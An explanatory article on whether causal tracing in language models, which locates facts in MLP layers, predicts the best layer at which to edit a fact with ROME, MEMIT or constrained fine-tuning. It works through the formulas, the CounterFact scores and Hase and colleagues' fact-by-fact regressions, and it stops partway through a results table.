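# Why locating a fact in a language model poorly predicts the best layer to edit

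## Causal tracing, fact editing and the choice of layer

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. After the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a capable model puts most of its probability on "Seattle". It has no database to look this up in, so the fact must somehow be stored in the numerical weights that training produced. Some researchers try to localize such a fact, which means finding the parts of the network that carry it while the model answers. Others try to edit it by changing a small share of the weights so that the model gives a new answer. This would let them correct an error or replace outdated information without retraining the model.

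ROME and MEMIT, two influential fact editors from 2022, change a model's weights at layers where a method called causal tracing had located facts. A year later, another group found that the tracing results for an individual fact have almost no bearing on how well editing it at a given layer works.

### Facts and transformer layers

Research on this question defines a fact narrowly, as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Paris (subject), "is located in" (relation) and France (object). A prompt expresses the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the object. The triples run in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" count as two facts, and changing both takes two edits.

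A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Much of the early evidence comes from GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and the older GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Both are tiny compared with the models of 2026.

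Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, always from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP layer, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the vector at one token position after layer *l* as

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

where *a* is the attention output and *m* the MLP output. Both parts add to the vector that is already there; neither replaces it. The usual name for this running sum is the residual stream, and the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of web articles on the internals of these networks, describes every attention and MLP layer as reading from the stream and writing back to it. The final vector at a position is therefore the embedding plus all the attention outputs plus all the MLP outputs. A late layer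 receives only the total, with no record of which earlier layer contributed what.

The MLP layer itself consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function σ between them:

$$m = W k, \qquad k = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

Here *x* is the normalized input from the residual stream. The first matrix expands it, typically to four times its length, and the second matrix *W*, the down-projection, reduces it to the original length.

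In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed viewing this arrangement as a memory. Each hidden unit has a "key" in the first matrix, which detects patterns, and a "value" in the second. The better the input matches a key, the more of that key's value goes into the output. To test this idea, they randomly chose 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training passages that triggered each key most strongly. Graduate students who read the passages found at least one recognizable pattern for every key, such as text about television shows or phrases ending in a time range.

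The values were harder to interpret. In layers 1 to 10, the word that a value promoted most almost never matched the word that followed the key's strongest passage. From layer 11 upwards, the match rate rose to about 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input also activated hundreds of a layer's 4,096 memories. Treating the layer as a set of memories describes its arithmetic well, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, from 2025, still starts from the same formula. But this description gives no reason to expect each memory to hold a single fact.

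### Causal tracing, step by step

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to measure how much the activations at one place in the network contribute to a correct answer. The method runs the model three times on the same prompt.

1. In the clean run the prompt goes in unchanged. The researcher saves all internal activations and notes the probability of the correct answer.
2. In the corrupted run the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and leaves the rest of the prompt intact. The model can no longer tell which subject the prompt is about, and the probability of the correct answer usually drops.
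3. In the restored run the noise stays, but at a chosen token and layer the researcher overwrites the activation with the one saved from the clean run and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the probability recovers, the restored activation carried information about the fact.

The noise has to be strong enough to create a usable gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Meng and colleagues found the gap too small when the Gaussian noise had the same standard deviation as the token embeddings, so they tripled the noise's standard deviation. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the stronger noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%.

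They reported the recovery as a plain difference in probability. Hase and colleagues divide it by the amount that the noise took away, which makes facts with different starting probabilities comparable:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

A tracing effect of 0 means restoring the activation recovered none of the lost probability, and 1 means it recovered all of it. For the Space Needle prompt, Hase and colleagues report a clean probability of 0.923 for "Seattle" and a noised probability of 0.001. If restoring the MLP outputs around some layer raised the noised probability to 0.40 (an invented figure), the tracing effect there would be (0.40 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.399 / 0.922, or about 0.43.

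A layer's tracing effect depends on how many layers researchers restore together and how they combine effects across tokens. Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single MLP output generally has a negligible effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers together. Hase and colleagues use a window of five by default, so their effect at layer 10 comes from restoring layers 8 to 12. Wider windows give larger effects but a less precise location. They also distort comparisons near the ends of the network, where part of the window falls outside it. With a window of ten, the figure for layer 5 covers layers 1 to 10 but the figure for layer 1 covers only layers 1 to 5, which gives layer 5 an advantage unrelated to the fact. Tracing produces an effect for each token and layer, and Hase and colleagues reduce these to one number per layer by taking the largest effect over all tokens.

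Causal tracing swaps activations during a single pass through the network and leaves the weights unchanged, whereas editing changes the weights, and that change applies to every later prompt.

### How ROME changes a weight matrix

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes the down-projection *W* of one MLP layer, the edit layer. Its designers, Meng and colleagues, use "key" and "value" for whole vectors rather than single hidden units. The key *k* is the vector that enters *W* when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and the value *Wk* is the vector that comes out. ROME edits a fact by replacing *W* with a new matrix *W′* that turns the subject's key into a new value *v*.

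The key is easy to get. ROME runs the model on the subject's name and records the vector that enters *W* at the last subject token. Since that vector depends somewhat on the preceding words, ROME averages it over several short random texts placed before the name.

ROME finds the new value by gradient descent. With all weights frozen, it replaces the MLP output at the last subject token with a trial vector and adjusts that vector, for at most 20 steps, until the model predicts the new object. A second term in the objective penalizes any change in what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that an edit moving the Space Needle to Paris does not also change what kind of thing the model describes it as.

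What remains is a problem in linear algebra. Write the new matrix as *W′ = W + Δ*. The condition *W′k = v* then becomes

$$\Delta k = v - Wk$$

and many matrices Δ satisfy it. ROME takes the one that least disturbs the outputs for everything else stored in the layer. Let the columns of a matrix *K* be the old keys, and let *C = KKᵀ*. The disturbance is the squared size of *ΔK*. Minimizing it under the condition above, with a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, gives

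$$\Delta C = \Lambda k^{\top}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = \Lambda k^{\top} C^{-1}.$$

Putting this back into the condition yields Λ = (*v − Wk*) / (*kᵀC⁻¹k*), and the full update is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top} C^{-1}}{k^{\top} C^{-1} k}$$

which is also the compact form in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026). The change is a column vector times a row vector, hence "rank-one". Nobody has a list of the old keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from 100,000 key vectors that they recorded while the model processed Wikipedia text.

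A two-dimensional case shows what the formula does. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The layer now returns *Wk* = (2, 1), so the output for this key has to shift by (−2, 2). If *C* is the identity matrix, the denominator is *kᵀk* = 2 and

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

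Multiplying out gives *W′k* = (0, 3), as intended. A subject with the key (1, −1), which is at right angles to *k*, gets the same output as before, (2, −1). A subject with the key (1, 0) overlaps with *k* and gets half of the shift, so its output moves from (2, 0) to (1, 1). This is how an edit to one subject can unintentionally change the answers about similar ones.

The matrix *C* reduces the leak where it would do the most harm. Suppose the old keys mostly point along the first axis, so that *C* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The same calculation gives a Δ that still sends *k* to (0, 3), but the key (1, 0) now gets only a fifth of the shift, while the rare key (0, 1) gets four fifths.

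The algebra is the same for every layer. If *C* is invertible, the denominator is positive for every nonzero key, so *W′k = v* has an exact solution in any layer, even in a network with random weights that stores no facts. Solving the equation is therefore not evidence that the layer stored the fact before the edit.

The search for *v* is the step that can fail. It needs a vector that, as the MLP output at the last subject token in the edited layer, makes the later layers produce the new answer. If the prompt continues after the subject, no such vector exists in the last layer, because no later attention can carry it to the position where the model predicts the next word. For all other layers, only experiments can show whether a suitable *v* exists and whether it also works for other wordings of the prompt.

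### MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues built MEMIT (*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, 2022) because ROME inserts one fact at a time. When they applied ROME repeatedly to GPT-J, it performed well up to ten edits but had begun to degrade by 32. MEMIT can insert thousands of facts at once, and it differs from ROME in two ways.

It replaces the strict condition *W′k = v* with a compromise. With the keys of the new facts as the columns of *K₁* and the required shifts as the columns of *D*, the update is

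$$\Delta = D K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

where *C₀* stands for the old keys, multiplied by a constant that sets how much they count against the new ones. In the two-dimensional example, with the identity matrix for *C₀*, this formula delivers two thirds of the shift, and the output for *k* becomes about (0.67, 2.33) instead of (0, 3).

MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers. It first searches for a target vector in the residual stream at the last layer of a chosen range, which in GPT-J runs from layer 3 to layer 8. (Hase and colleagues count layers from 1 rather than 0, so they give the range as 4 to 9.) It then edits the layers one at a time, from lowest to highest. The edit to the first of the six layers is meant to supply a sixth of the required change, the next a fifth of what is still missing, and so on, with the last meant to supply all of the remainder. MEMIT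 recomputes the activations after each edit because changing one layer alters the keys in the layers above it.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats these two departures separately. It shows that ROME and MEMIT are both designed to preserve the outputs for old keys while storing new ones, but ROME uses an exact condition and MEMIT uses a least-squares term. Spreading the edit over layers is a separate, optional procedure. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) uses the same two objectives to edit Llama-3, a newer model.

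Constrained fine-tuning makes no assumption about keys, values or memories. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, simply trained a model on the new facts with a limit on how far the weights may move:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert_{\infty} \le \delta$$

Here *L* is the loss on the new facts, *θ₀* is the original weights, and the norm is the largest change in any single weight, so no weight may move by more than *δ*. They also tried limiting the overall length of the change, but the results were less stable. If *δ* is very small, the model does not learn the new fact, and if it is too large, the model forgets nearly everything else in the test. Hase and colleagues apply the method to either one MLP layer or five adjacent ones, with *δ* between 0.00001 and 0.0001 in GPT-J. The five-layer version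 and MEMIT can both edit exactly the layers that a five-layer tracing window restores.

Constrained fine-tuning is useful for a comparison with tracing because it uses gradient descent to find whatever change works at the chosen layer. ROME and MEMIT, by contrast, are built on a theory of where and how an MLP layer stores a fact.

### CounterFact and the three scores

Most of the experiments use CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues built for testing ROME. Each record pairs a true fact with a false replacement. For example, one record changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow. The prompt for the edit is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". The record also includes two paraphrases, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", and ten prompts about other subjects, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, for which the correct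 answer is Ankara and should stay Ankara after the edit. The replacements are deliberately false so that the model gives them a low probability at first, and a high probability afterwards must come from the edit.

Hase and colleagues score an edit on three counts, each on a scale on which 1 is best. Let *p* be the probability of the new, false answer before the edit and *p′* the probability after it. On the edited prompt itself,

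$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

which is the actual rise as a share of the possible rise. If "Glasgow" goes from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88 / 0.98, about 0.90. The paraphrase score uses the same formula on the reworded prompts and averages the results. If "Glasgow" only reaches 0.60 there, from 0.01, the score is about 0.60, and one would suspect that the edit has attached the answer to a particular string of words.

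The neighbourhood score measures how far the new answer has spilled over to the similar subjects:

$$\text{neighbourhood score} = 1 - \frac{|p' - p|}{0.5 + |p - 0.5|}$$

The denominator is the largest possible change from the starting value *p*. If the probability of "Glasgow" for the Turkish Red Crescent rises from 0.03 to 0.10, the score is 1 − 0.07 / 0.97, or about 0.93.

Meng and colleagues had mainly counted successes, with an edit passing if the new answer ended up more probable than the old one. An edit that leaves the new answer, "Glasgow", at 0.30 and the old answer, "Ankara", at 0.20 passes that test but has a rewrite score below 0.30. Results from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even when the dataset and the editor are the same.

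### Averages over layers and individual facts

With a tracing effect and a rewrite score for every fact at every layer, there are two ways to ask whether they go together. A layer-level comparison averages over facts and checks whether the layers with a high average tracing effect are also the layers where edits succeed on average. A fact-level comparison keeps the facts apart and checks whether a larger tracing effect for a particular fact at a particular layer goes with a better edit of that fact there. The two can disagree, as in this invented example with three facts and two layers:

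| Fact | Tracing effect, layer 5 | Rewrite score, layer 5 | Tracing effect, layer 15 | Rewrite score, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

In the bottom row, layer 5 has both the higher average tracing effect and the higher average rewrite score, so choosing the edit layer from the averages would work well. The rows for individual facts don't support choosing it by tracing. Tracing places fact C at layer 15, but editing fact C works much better at layer 5, as it does for A and B. Within each layer, the facts with larger tracing effects have slightly lower rewrite scores.

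Pooling all six pairs of numbers would not help either, because their positive correlation (about 0.35) comes entirely from the difference between the two layers. A regression on the edit layer alone explains 99% of the variance in the rewrite scores, which leaves almost nothing for tracing to explain. A fair test of tracing therefore has to hold the edit layer fixed and measure how much of the remaining variance the tracing effect explains.

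Averages are enough for choosing one default layer for all edits. But the claim that a fact should be edited where the model stores it is about individual facts, so a match between two averaged curves cannot establish it.

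## Layer averages: the first evidence that tracing finds the right layers

The 2022 case for choosing edit layers by causal tracing rests on averages. Meng and colleagues averaged the tracing results of 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL and found a peak in the middle layers. They then applied ROME at layers throughout the network, and its edits worked best at about the same layers.

### Where the average effect peaks

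Meng and colleagues first restored whole residual-stream vectors, one at a time, and measured how much each raised the probability of the correct answer, which noise had lowered by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring late-layer vectors at the last token of the prompt recovered much of the loss, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from that position. Recovery also peaked, unexpectedly, much earlier in the network, at the last subject token. Restoring the vector there at layer 15 (counting from 0) recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. An appendix to the same paper gives a lower figure for this peak, which works out at about 6.5 points.

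To separate the effects of MLP layers and attention, they restored either ten adjacent MLP outputs or ten adjacent attention outputs. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs raised the average probability of the correct answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, while restoring attention outputs raised it by only 1.6. Restoring attention outputs had its largest effect at the end of the prompt. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, which was 8.5% with noise alone and 27.0% without noise.

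| Restored outputs | Best location on average | Probability there | Probability with the best location for each fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten MLP layers | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 15.0% | 23.6% |
| Ten attention layers | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 16.5% | 19.4% |

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the early peak depends on the MLP layers. They again restored a clean vector at the subject, but this time they froze that token's MLP outputs at their noised values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of it. So a clean vector in an early layer helps only if the MLP layers above it can process it, and by the higher layers that processing is done. Freezing attention instead did not produce this pattern.

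To explain this, they proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve properties of the subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. Traces of four other models, from GPT-2 Medium with 334 million parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion, also showed strong MLP effects at the last subject token, although the effects peaked at a different layer in each model. The pattern also held with other kinds of random noise.

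The peak was less robust when the corruption was not noise. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) replaced the subject with another real one, for example the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, in 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL. They reproduced a clear MLP peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible when they replaced the subject. Across window sizes, the noise peak was two to five times as high. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states it never reaches on ordinary text, though they do not dismiss the noise results as an illusion. If the height of the peak depends this much on how the prompt is corrupted, it is an unreliable measure of how much of a fact the middle layers hold.

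The exact layer of the peak may not mean much either. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) includes a tracing experiment on Pythia-12B, the only one of six Pythia models that gave the answer, "Seattle", a usable probability. The paper reports two groups of layers with no clear trend within either, which fits a fact spread over many layers better than a fact held in one.

### ROME at every layer and token

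Meng and colleagues also tested the weights by running ROME at different combinations of layer and token across GPT-2 XL, taking the key from the chosen token each time. They measured whether each edit carried over to paraphrases and left the model's answers about similar subjects unchanged.

Edits worked best at the last subject token. At earlier or later tokens, they generalized poorly, affected other subjects, or both. Generalization and specificity both peaked in the middle layers, and generalization was best at the 18th layer. The ten-layer window with the largest MLP effect covers layers 13 to 22, which includes the 18th.

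ROME also performed very well at layer 18, which Meng and colleagues chose from the tracing results. Across 7,500 CounterFact records, the new answer became more probable than the old one on nearly all edited prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, the correct answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Constrained fine-tuning did about as well on the edited prompts but reached only 48.7% on paraphrases. However, this comparison is better evidence about the editing methods than about the layer, because the fine-tuning changed layer 0 instead of layer 18.

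Meng and colleagues also fine-tuned the attention weights at layer 33, near the center of the late attention peak, to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model produced the new location when given the original prompt. But when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, it still described the tower as a symbol of France, whereas the ROME-edited model described it as the symbol of Rome. They took this as support for their account, in which the middle MLP layers recall the fact and late attention only reads it out.

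The result fits that account, but it is also evidence against using the tracing effect alone to choose where to edit. As the table shows, editing attention worked much worse than editing the MLP layers, even though restoring late attention recovered slightly more probability than restoring the middle MLP layers. Choosing the MLP layers therefore requires either the theory about what each part does or an editing experiment. The two edits also used different methods, fine-tuning for attention and ROME for the MLP layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location.

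### MEMIT's five sets of layers

Meng and colleagues traced 501 facts in GPT-J to choose the range of layers that MEMIT edits. At each layer, they measured how much restoring a vector helped the model recover the fact, first normally and then with the MLP outputs at the last subject token frozen. A large gap means that the vector's effect depends heavily on the MLP layers. The gap shrank after layer 8, so they ended the range there.

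They checked this choice by running MEMIT on five sets of MLP layers. Four sets were in the region with high tracing effects, and the fifth consisted of late layers with low effects. Editing more layers made the edits more specific and more successful on both the original prompts and paraphrases. The late set did considerably worse. Editing attention layers instead of MLP layers also did considerably worse. They concluded that the results "confirm the importance of the causal analysis to MEMIT's performance."

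That conclusion is stronger than the design supports. The only set with low tracing effects was also the only late set, so we can't tell whether editing it failed because the facts were elsewhere or because late layers are a bad place for any edit of this kind. A better control would be a set of equal size with low tracing effects that is not late. The four sets inside the region also don't show that a larger tracing effect leads to a better edit, since editing a larger set may work better because it spreads the change over more layers. Settling this requires testing edits across the whole network, which researchers have since done on newer models.

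The preference for editing several layers has lasted. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT rather than ROME because earlier studies report that facts are spread across several layers.

### What the averages support

The evidence for tracing is strongest on token position. Tracing unexpectedly identified the last subject token as especially important, and ROME then worked better there than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues, who reject tracing as a guide to the edit layer, accept this finding. They add that comparing results fact by fact would strengthen it, because this could rule out other influences such as the edit layer.

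For some facts, the decisive token is at the start of the subject's name instead of the end. Meng and colleagues found that when GPT-2 XL recalls that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo, the decisive token is "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly matters. For the maker of Windows Media Player it is "Windows", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died it is "Madame". An average over 1,000 facts doesn't show whether ROME should use a different token for these.

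The averages also give a reasonable rule for choosing a layer, which is to edit in the early or middle part of the network, not near the end. But Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit at the traced location doesn't show that edits get better as the tracing effect gets larger, that the edit has to happen there, or that no other location would be better.

The 2022 tracing results already suggested that the best location differs between facts. Restoring MLP outputs at the location that was best on average raised the probability of the correct answer to 15.0%, while choosing the best location separately for each fact raised it to 23.6%, close to the original 27.0%. Some of the gain from choosing separately is luck, since the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. The rest must come from facts whose peak is at another token, another layer or both.

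The peak layer for a single fact can vary with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring localization and editing, traced the location of the Eiffel Tower with different prompts. The peak was at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a prompt calling it the most iconic structure. These layers are in the same general region, but a single-layer editor has to choose one of them for an edit that should work for all the wordings.

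Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. They never claimed that each fact has its own best layer. If they are right, the exact layer where tracing peaks for a fact should make little difference to editing, as long as the edit stays in the middle layers. The conjecture explains why a single default layer works, but it also implies that editors can't use the tracing results for a particular fact to choose which layer to change.

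### Why two matching peaks are weak evidence

If the tracing results were unrelated to editing, and the best edit layer in GPT-2 XL were equally likely to be any of the 48 layers, it would still fall in the ten-layer window with the largest MLP effect about 21% of the time (10/48). Excluding the last layers, where edits would probably fail anyway, makes a chance match even more likely.

The 48 points on the tracing curve are also far from independent. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers, which makes the curve smooth almost by construction, and fewer than five windows fit into the network without overlapping. Two smooth curves that each rise and fall once can easily be highly correlated even if neither influences the other.

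More importantly, both curves have reasons to peak in the middle that are unrelated to where a particular fact is stored. Later attention has to carry forward an MLP output at the last subject token, whether tracing has restored that output or an edit has changed it, so both curves have to drop towards the end of the network. In the first layers, attention has not yet gathered the whole name at its last token, so the vector for "Electric" in Mitsubishi Electric is still much like the one in General Electric. Restoring an MLP output there should recover little about the company, and an edit keyed to it could easily affect other companies. These two constraints could make both curves peak in the middle even if tracing were useless for choosing between layers in that range.

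A larger tracing window can also move peaks towards the middle layers. When Hase and colleagues used smaller windows in GPT-J, the peaks of individual facts shifted towards the first and last layers. This effect can't explain the average peak in GPT-2 XL, which is too far from either end of the model for a ten-layer window to be cut short, but it is a reason to be cautious about peaks in shallower models.

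Meng and colleagues used a sample of 50 CounterFact records to search for good layers to fine-tune, and none of the layers they chose was in the middle region that tracing identified. For constrained fine-tuning, they chose layer 0 in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For unconstrained fine-tuning, they chose layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J. If the middle layers were the best place to edit because the facts are there, we would expect other editors to do best there too. The sample was small and fine-tuning was a worse editor than ROME, so I would not read much into the exact layers, but the results suggest that the best edit layer depends on the editor as well as on the model.

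The match between the average curves can't show whether tracing finds the right layer for an individual fact. If we shuffled the tracing results of all 1,000 facts, so that each fact got another fact's tracing curve, the average curve would stay the same and would match the average editing curve just as well. But any link between where tracing places a fact and where an edit to that fact works would be gone. Detecting such a link requires a fact-by-fact comparison. Hase and colleagues made one a year later and found that the tracing effect explained almost none of the variation in edit success that the choice of layer didn't already explain.

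## Fact-by-fact correlations: the 2023 study

Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal, Been Kim and Asma Ghandeharioun, of Google Research and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, tested whether editing a given fact works better at a layer where that fact's tracing effect is larger. The 2022 averages could not replace this fact-by-fact comparison. Hase and colleagues presented the study as a spotlight poster at NeurIPS 2023, a machine-learning conference.

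### The facts and the layers

The main experiment used GPT-J. Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept only the facts that GPT-J already knew, because tracing can't locate a fact that the model doesn't have. They had the model continue each prompt for 36 tokens, always with the most probable next token, and counted a fact as known if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the continuation. This happened for 32.6% of the prompts, which left 652 facts.

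This test is lenient. Tracing measures the probability that the correct answer comes immediately after the prompt, which can be low even if the model reaches the answer a few words later. For a separate experiment on erasing facts, Hase and colleagues required this probability to be at least 0.02, and only 489 of the 652 facts qualified. For the other 163, a quarter of the sample, the tracing effect is a ratio of two very small numbers. For example, if noise lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.010 to 0.002 and restoring some activations brings it back to 0.006, the tracing effect is 0.5, the same as for a fact that falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and recovers to 0.5. Small fluctuations can easily distort ratios like the first one, and random error of this kind weakens any correlation.

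For each fact, the researchers traced the MLP layers with a window of five and used the largest effect across all tokens as each layer's tracing effect. They then edited the fact at layers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, and at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J. They measured success mainly by the rewrite score because ROME's main objective is to raise the probability of the new answer.

They tuned each editor on the first 100 CounterFact records with edits at layer 6, so layer 6 may have a small advantage over the other layers. This shouldn't affect comparisons between facts at the same layer, because the settings were the same for every fact.

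### Where individual facts peak

The tracing effects of the 652 facts peak at layers spread over much of the network. In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 4 to 9 and ROME edits layer 6. For many facts, the peak is outside that range, including at layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20.

ROME's average rewrite score at layer 6 is 99%. With an average that high, only a few percent of the facts can have scored below one half, so ROME must have succeeded on most of the facts that peak outside the usual range. If facts had to be edited at the layer where they peak, ROME should have failed often at layer 6.

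The position of a peak is a crude summary, though. A fact with a tracing effect of 0.30 at layer 17 and 0.29 at layer 6 counts as peaking at layer 17, even though the two effects are nearly equal. Changing the tracing window also shifts the peaks. The main analysis therefore uses the size of the tracing effect at the edit layer rather than the peak's position.

### Correlations at a single layer

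At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and ROME's rewrite score was −0.13 (p < 0.001). Facts with larger tracing effects at layer 6 were therefore slightly harder to edit there, whereas they should have been easier to edit if tracing were a good guide. The relationship is weak, accounting for only 1.7% of the variance in rewrite scores at that layer. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero, and Hase and colleagues emphasize that this is the typical result.

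The minus sign probably means little. Rewrite scores at layer 6 average 99%, so the correlation there depends on small differences near the top of the scale. It also shrinks to −0.006 with the ROME paper's original measures, which aren't rescaled. Those measures define an edit's success as the probability of the new answer minus the probability of the old one, and the tracing effect as the rise in probability from restoring activations at the last subject token.

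This repeat also helps with the 163 facts to which GPT-J assigned a very low probability. Without the division, a recovery from 0.002 to 0.006 counts as 0.004, so it no longer looks like a large effect. If unstable ratios had obscured a positive correlation at layer 6, it should have appeared here.

### Edit layer against tracing effect

To compare the importance of the edit layer with that of the tracing effect, Hase and colleagues fitted three linear regressions to the rewrite scores. Write *S* for the rewrite score of fact *i* at layer *l*, *T* for its tracing effect there, and *e* for the error:

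$$\text{layer only:}\quad S_{il} = a_l + e_{il}$$

$$\text{tracing only:}\quad S_{il} = b_0 + b_1 T_{il} + e_{il}$$

$$\text{both:}\quad S_{il} = a_l + b_l T_{il} + e_{il}$$

The layer-only regression predicts a layer's average score for every fact at that layer. The tracing-only regression fits one straight line to all the data, regardless of layer. The combined regression fits a separate line at each layer, so its prediction for each fact can vary with the tracing effect.

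For ROME, the R² was 0.947 with the edit layer alone, 0.016 with the tracing effect alone, and 0.948 with both. Adding the tracing effect to the edit layer thus explains only another 0.1% of the variance. The layer-only regression's predictions of the rewrite score were off by 0.02 on average, compared with 0.21 for the tracing-only regression.

The combined regression fits a separate line for each layer, so it can capture a relationship between tracing effects and edit success even if that relationship is positive at one layer and negative at another. A negative relationship also raises R² as much as a positive one. Since the correlation at layer 6 was negative, even the gain of 0.001 does not necessarily mean that stronger tracing effects go with better edits.

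ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except layer 28, the last one, where an edit comes too late to affect the answer. Most of the variation that the edit layer explains (R² = 0.947) must therefore be the difference between layer 28 and the others. The high R² doesn't mean that choosing carefully among the early and middle layers makes a big difference to the rewrite score. ROME's scores also left little variation for tracing to explain, which makes the results for other editors important.

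### What the F-test measures

The course slides *Nested F-tests for groups of variables* define two models as nested when the larger completely contains the smaller. The layer-only regression is nested in the combined one because setting every slope *b* in the combined regression to zero gives the layer-only regression.

Adding predictors to a regression fitted in this way never lowers R². If someone replaced all the tracing effects with random numbers, the combined regression would still find some accidental pattern and fit the scores slightly better. The F-test checks whether the improvement is larger than such accidents usually produce. In the formula from *Lesson 10*, a course page on the test, SSE is the sum of squared errors, *R* is the reduced (smaller) model, *F* is the full one, and df is the number of data points minus the number of fitted parameters:

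$$F = \frac{\big(SSE(R) - SSE(F)\big)/(df_R - df_F)}{SSE(F)/df_F}$$

The numerator is the reduction in squared error per added predictor. The denominator is the squared error that remains, per degree of freedom. Dividing both by the total variation in the scores gives a version that uses R²:

$$F = \frac{(R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{layer}})/q}{(1 - R^2_{\text{both}})/df_F}$$

where *q* is the number of added slopes.

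The published figures for ROME are enough for a rough calculation. With 652 facts at eight layers there are 5,216 rewrite scores. (Including layer 6 as a ninth layer hardly changes the result.) The combined regression has eight intercepts and eight slopes, which leaves 5,200 degrees of freedom, so

$$F \approx \frac{0.001/8}{0.052/5200} = \frac{0.000125}{0.00001} = 12.5$$

If tracing effects were unrelated to the scores, F would average about 1 and exceed 4 less than once in 10,000 experiments. An F of 12.5 is therefore highly significant, even though the gain in R² is tiny.

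Such a small gain is statistically significant because the sample is large. With thousands of scores, accidental patterns mostly cancel out, so the test can detect a very weak relationship. With only 65 facts, the same R² values would give an F of about 1.2, which is well within the range of chance. The p-value measures how surprising the gain would be if tracing had no relationship to the scores, not whether the gain is large enough to be useful. A gain of 0.001 is too small to be useful for choosing an edit layer.

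The p-values are also approximate, because the standard F-test assumes that errors are independent and equally variable at every layer. Each fact appears once per layer, and a fact that is hard to edit at layer 5 may also be hard to edit at layer 9. The spread of scores can also differ between layers, especially when an editing method succeeds on nearly every fact at some layers. The R² values don't depend on these assumptions, so they summarize the experiment better.

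### The four editors

Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with MEMIT, set to edit five layers, and with constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The table gives the R² values for the standard task of replacing a true answer with a false one.

| Editor | Edit layer only | Tracing effect only | Both | Gain from tracing | p-value of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 0.756 | 0.062 | 0.758 | 0.002 | < 0.0001 |
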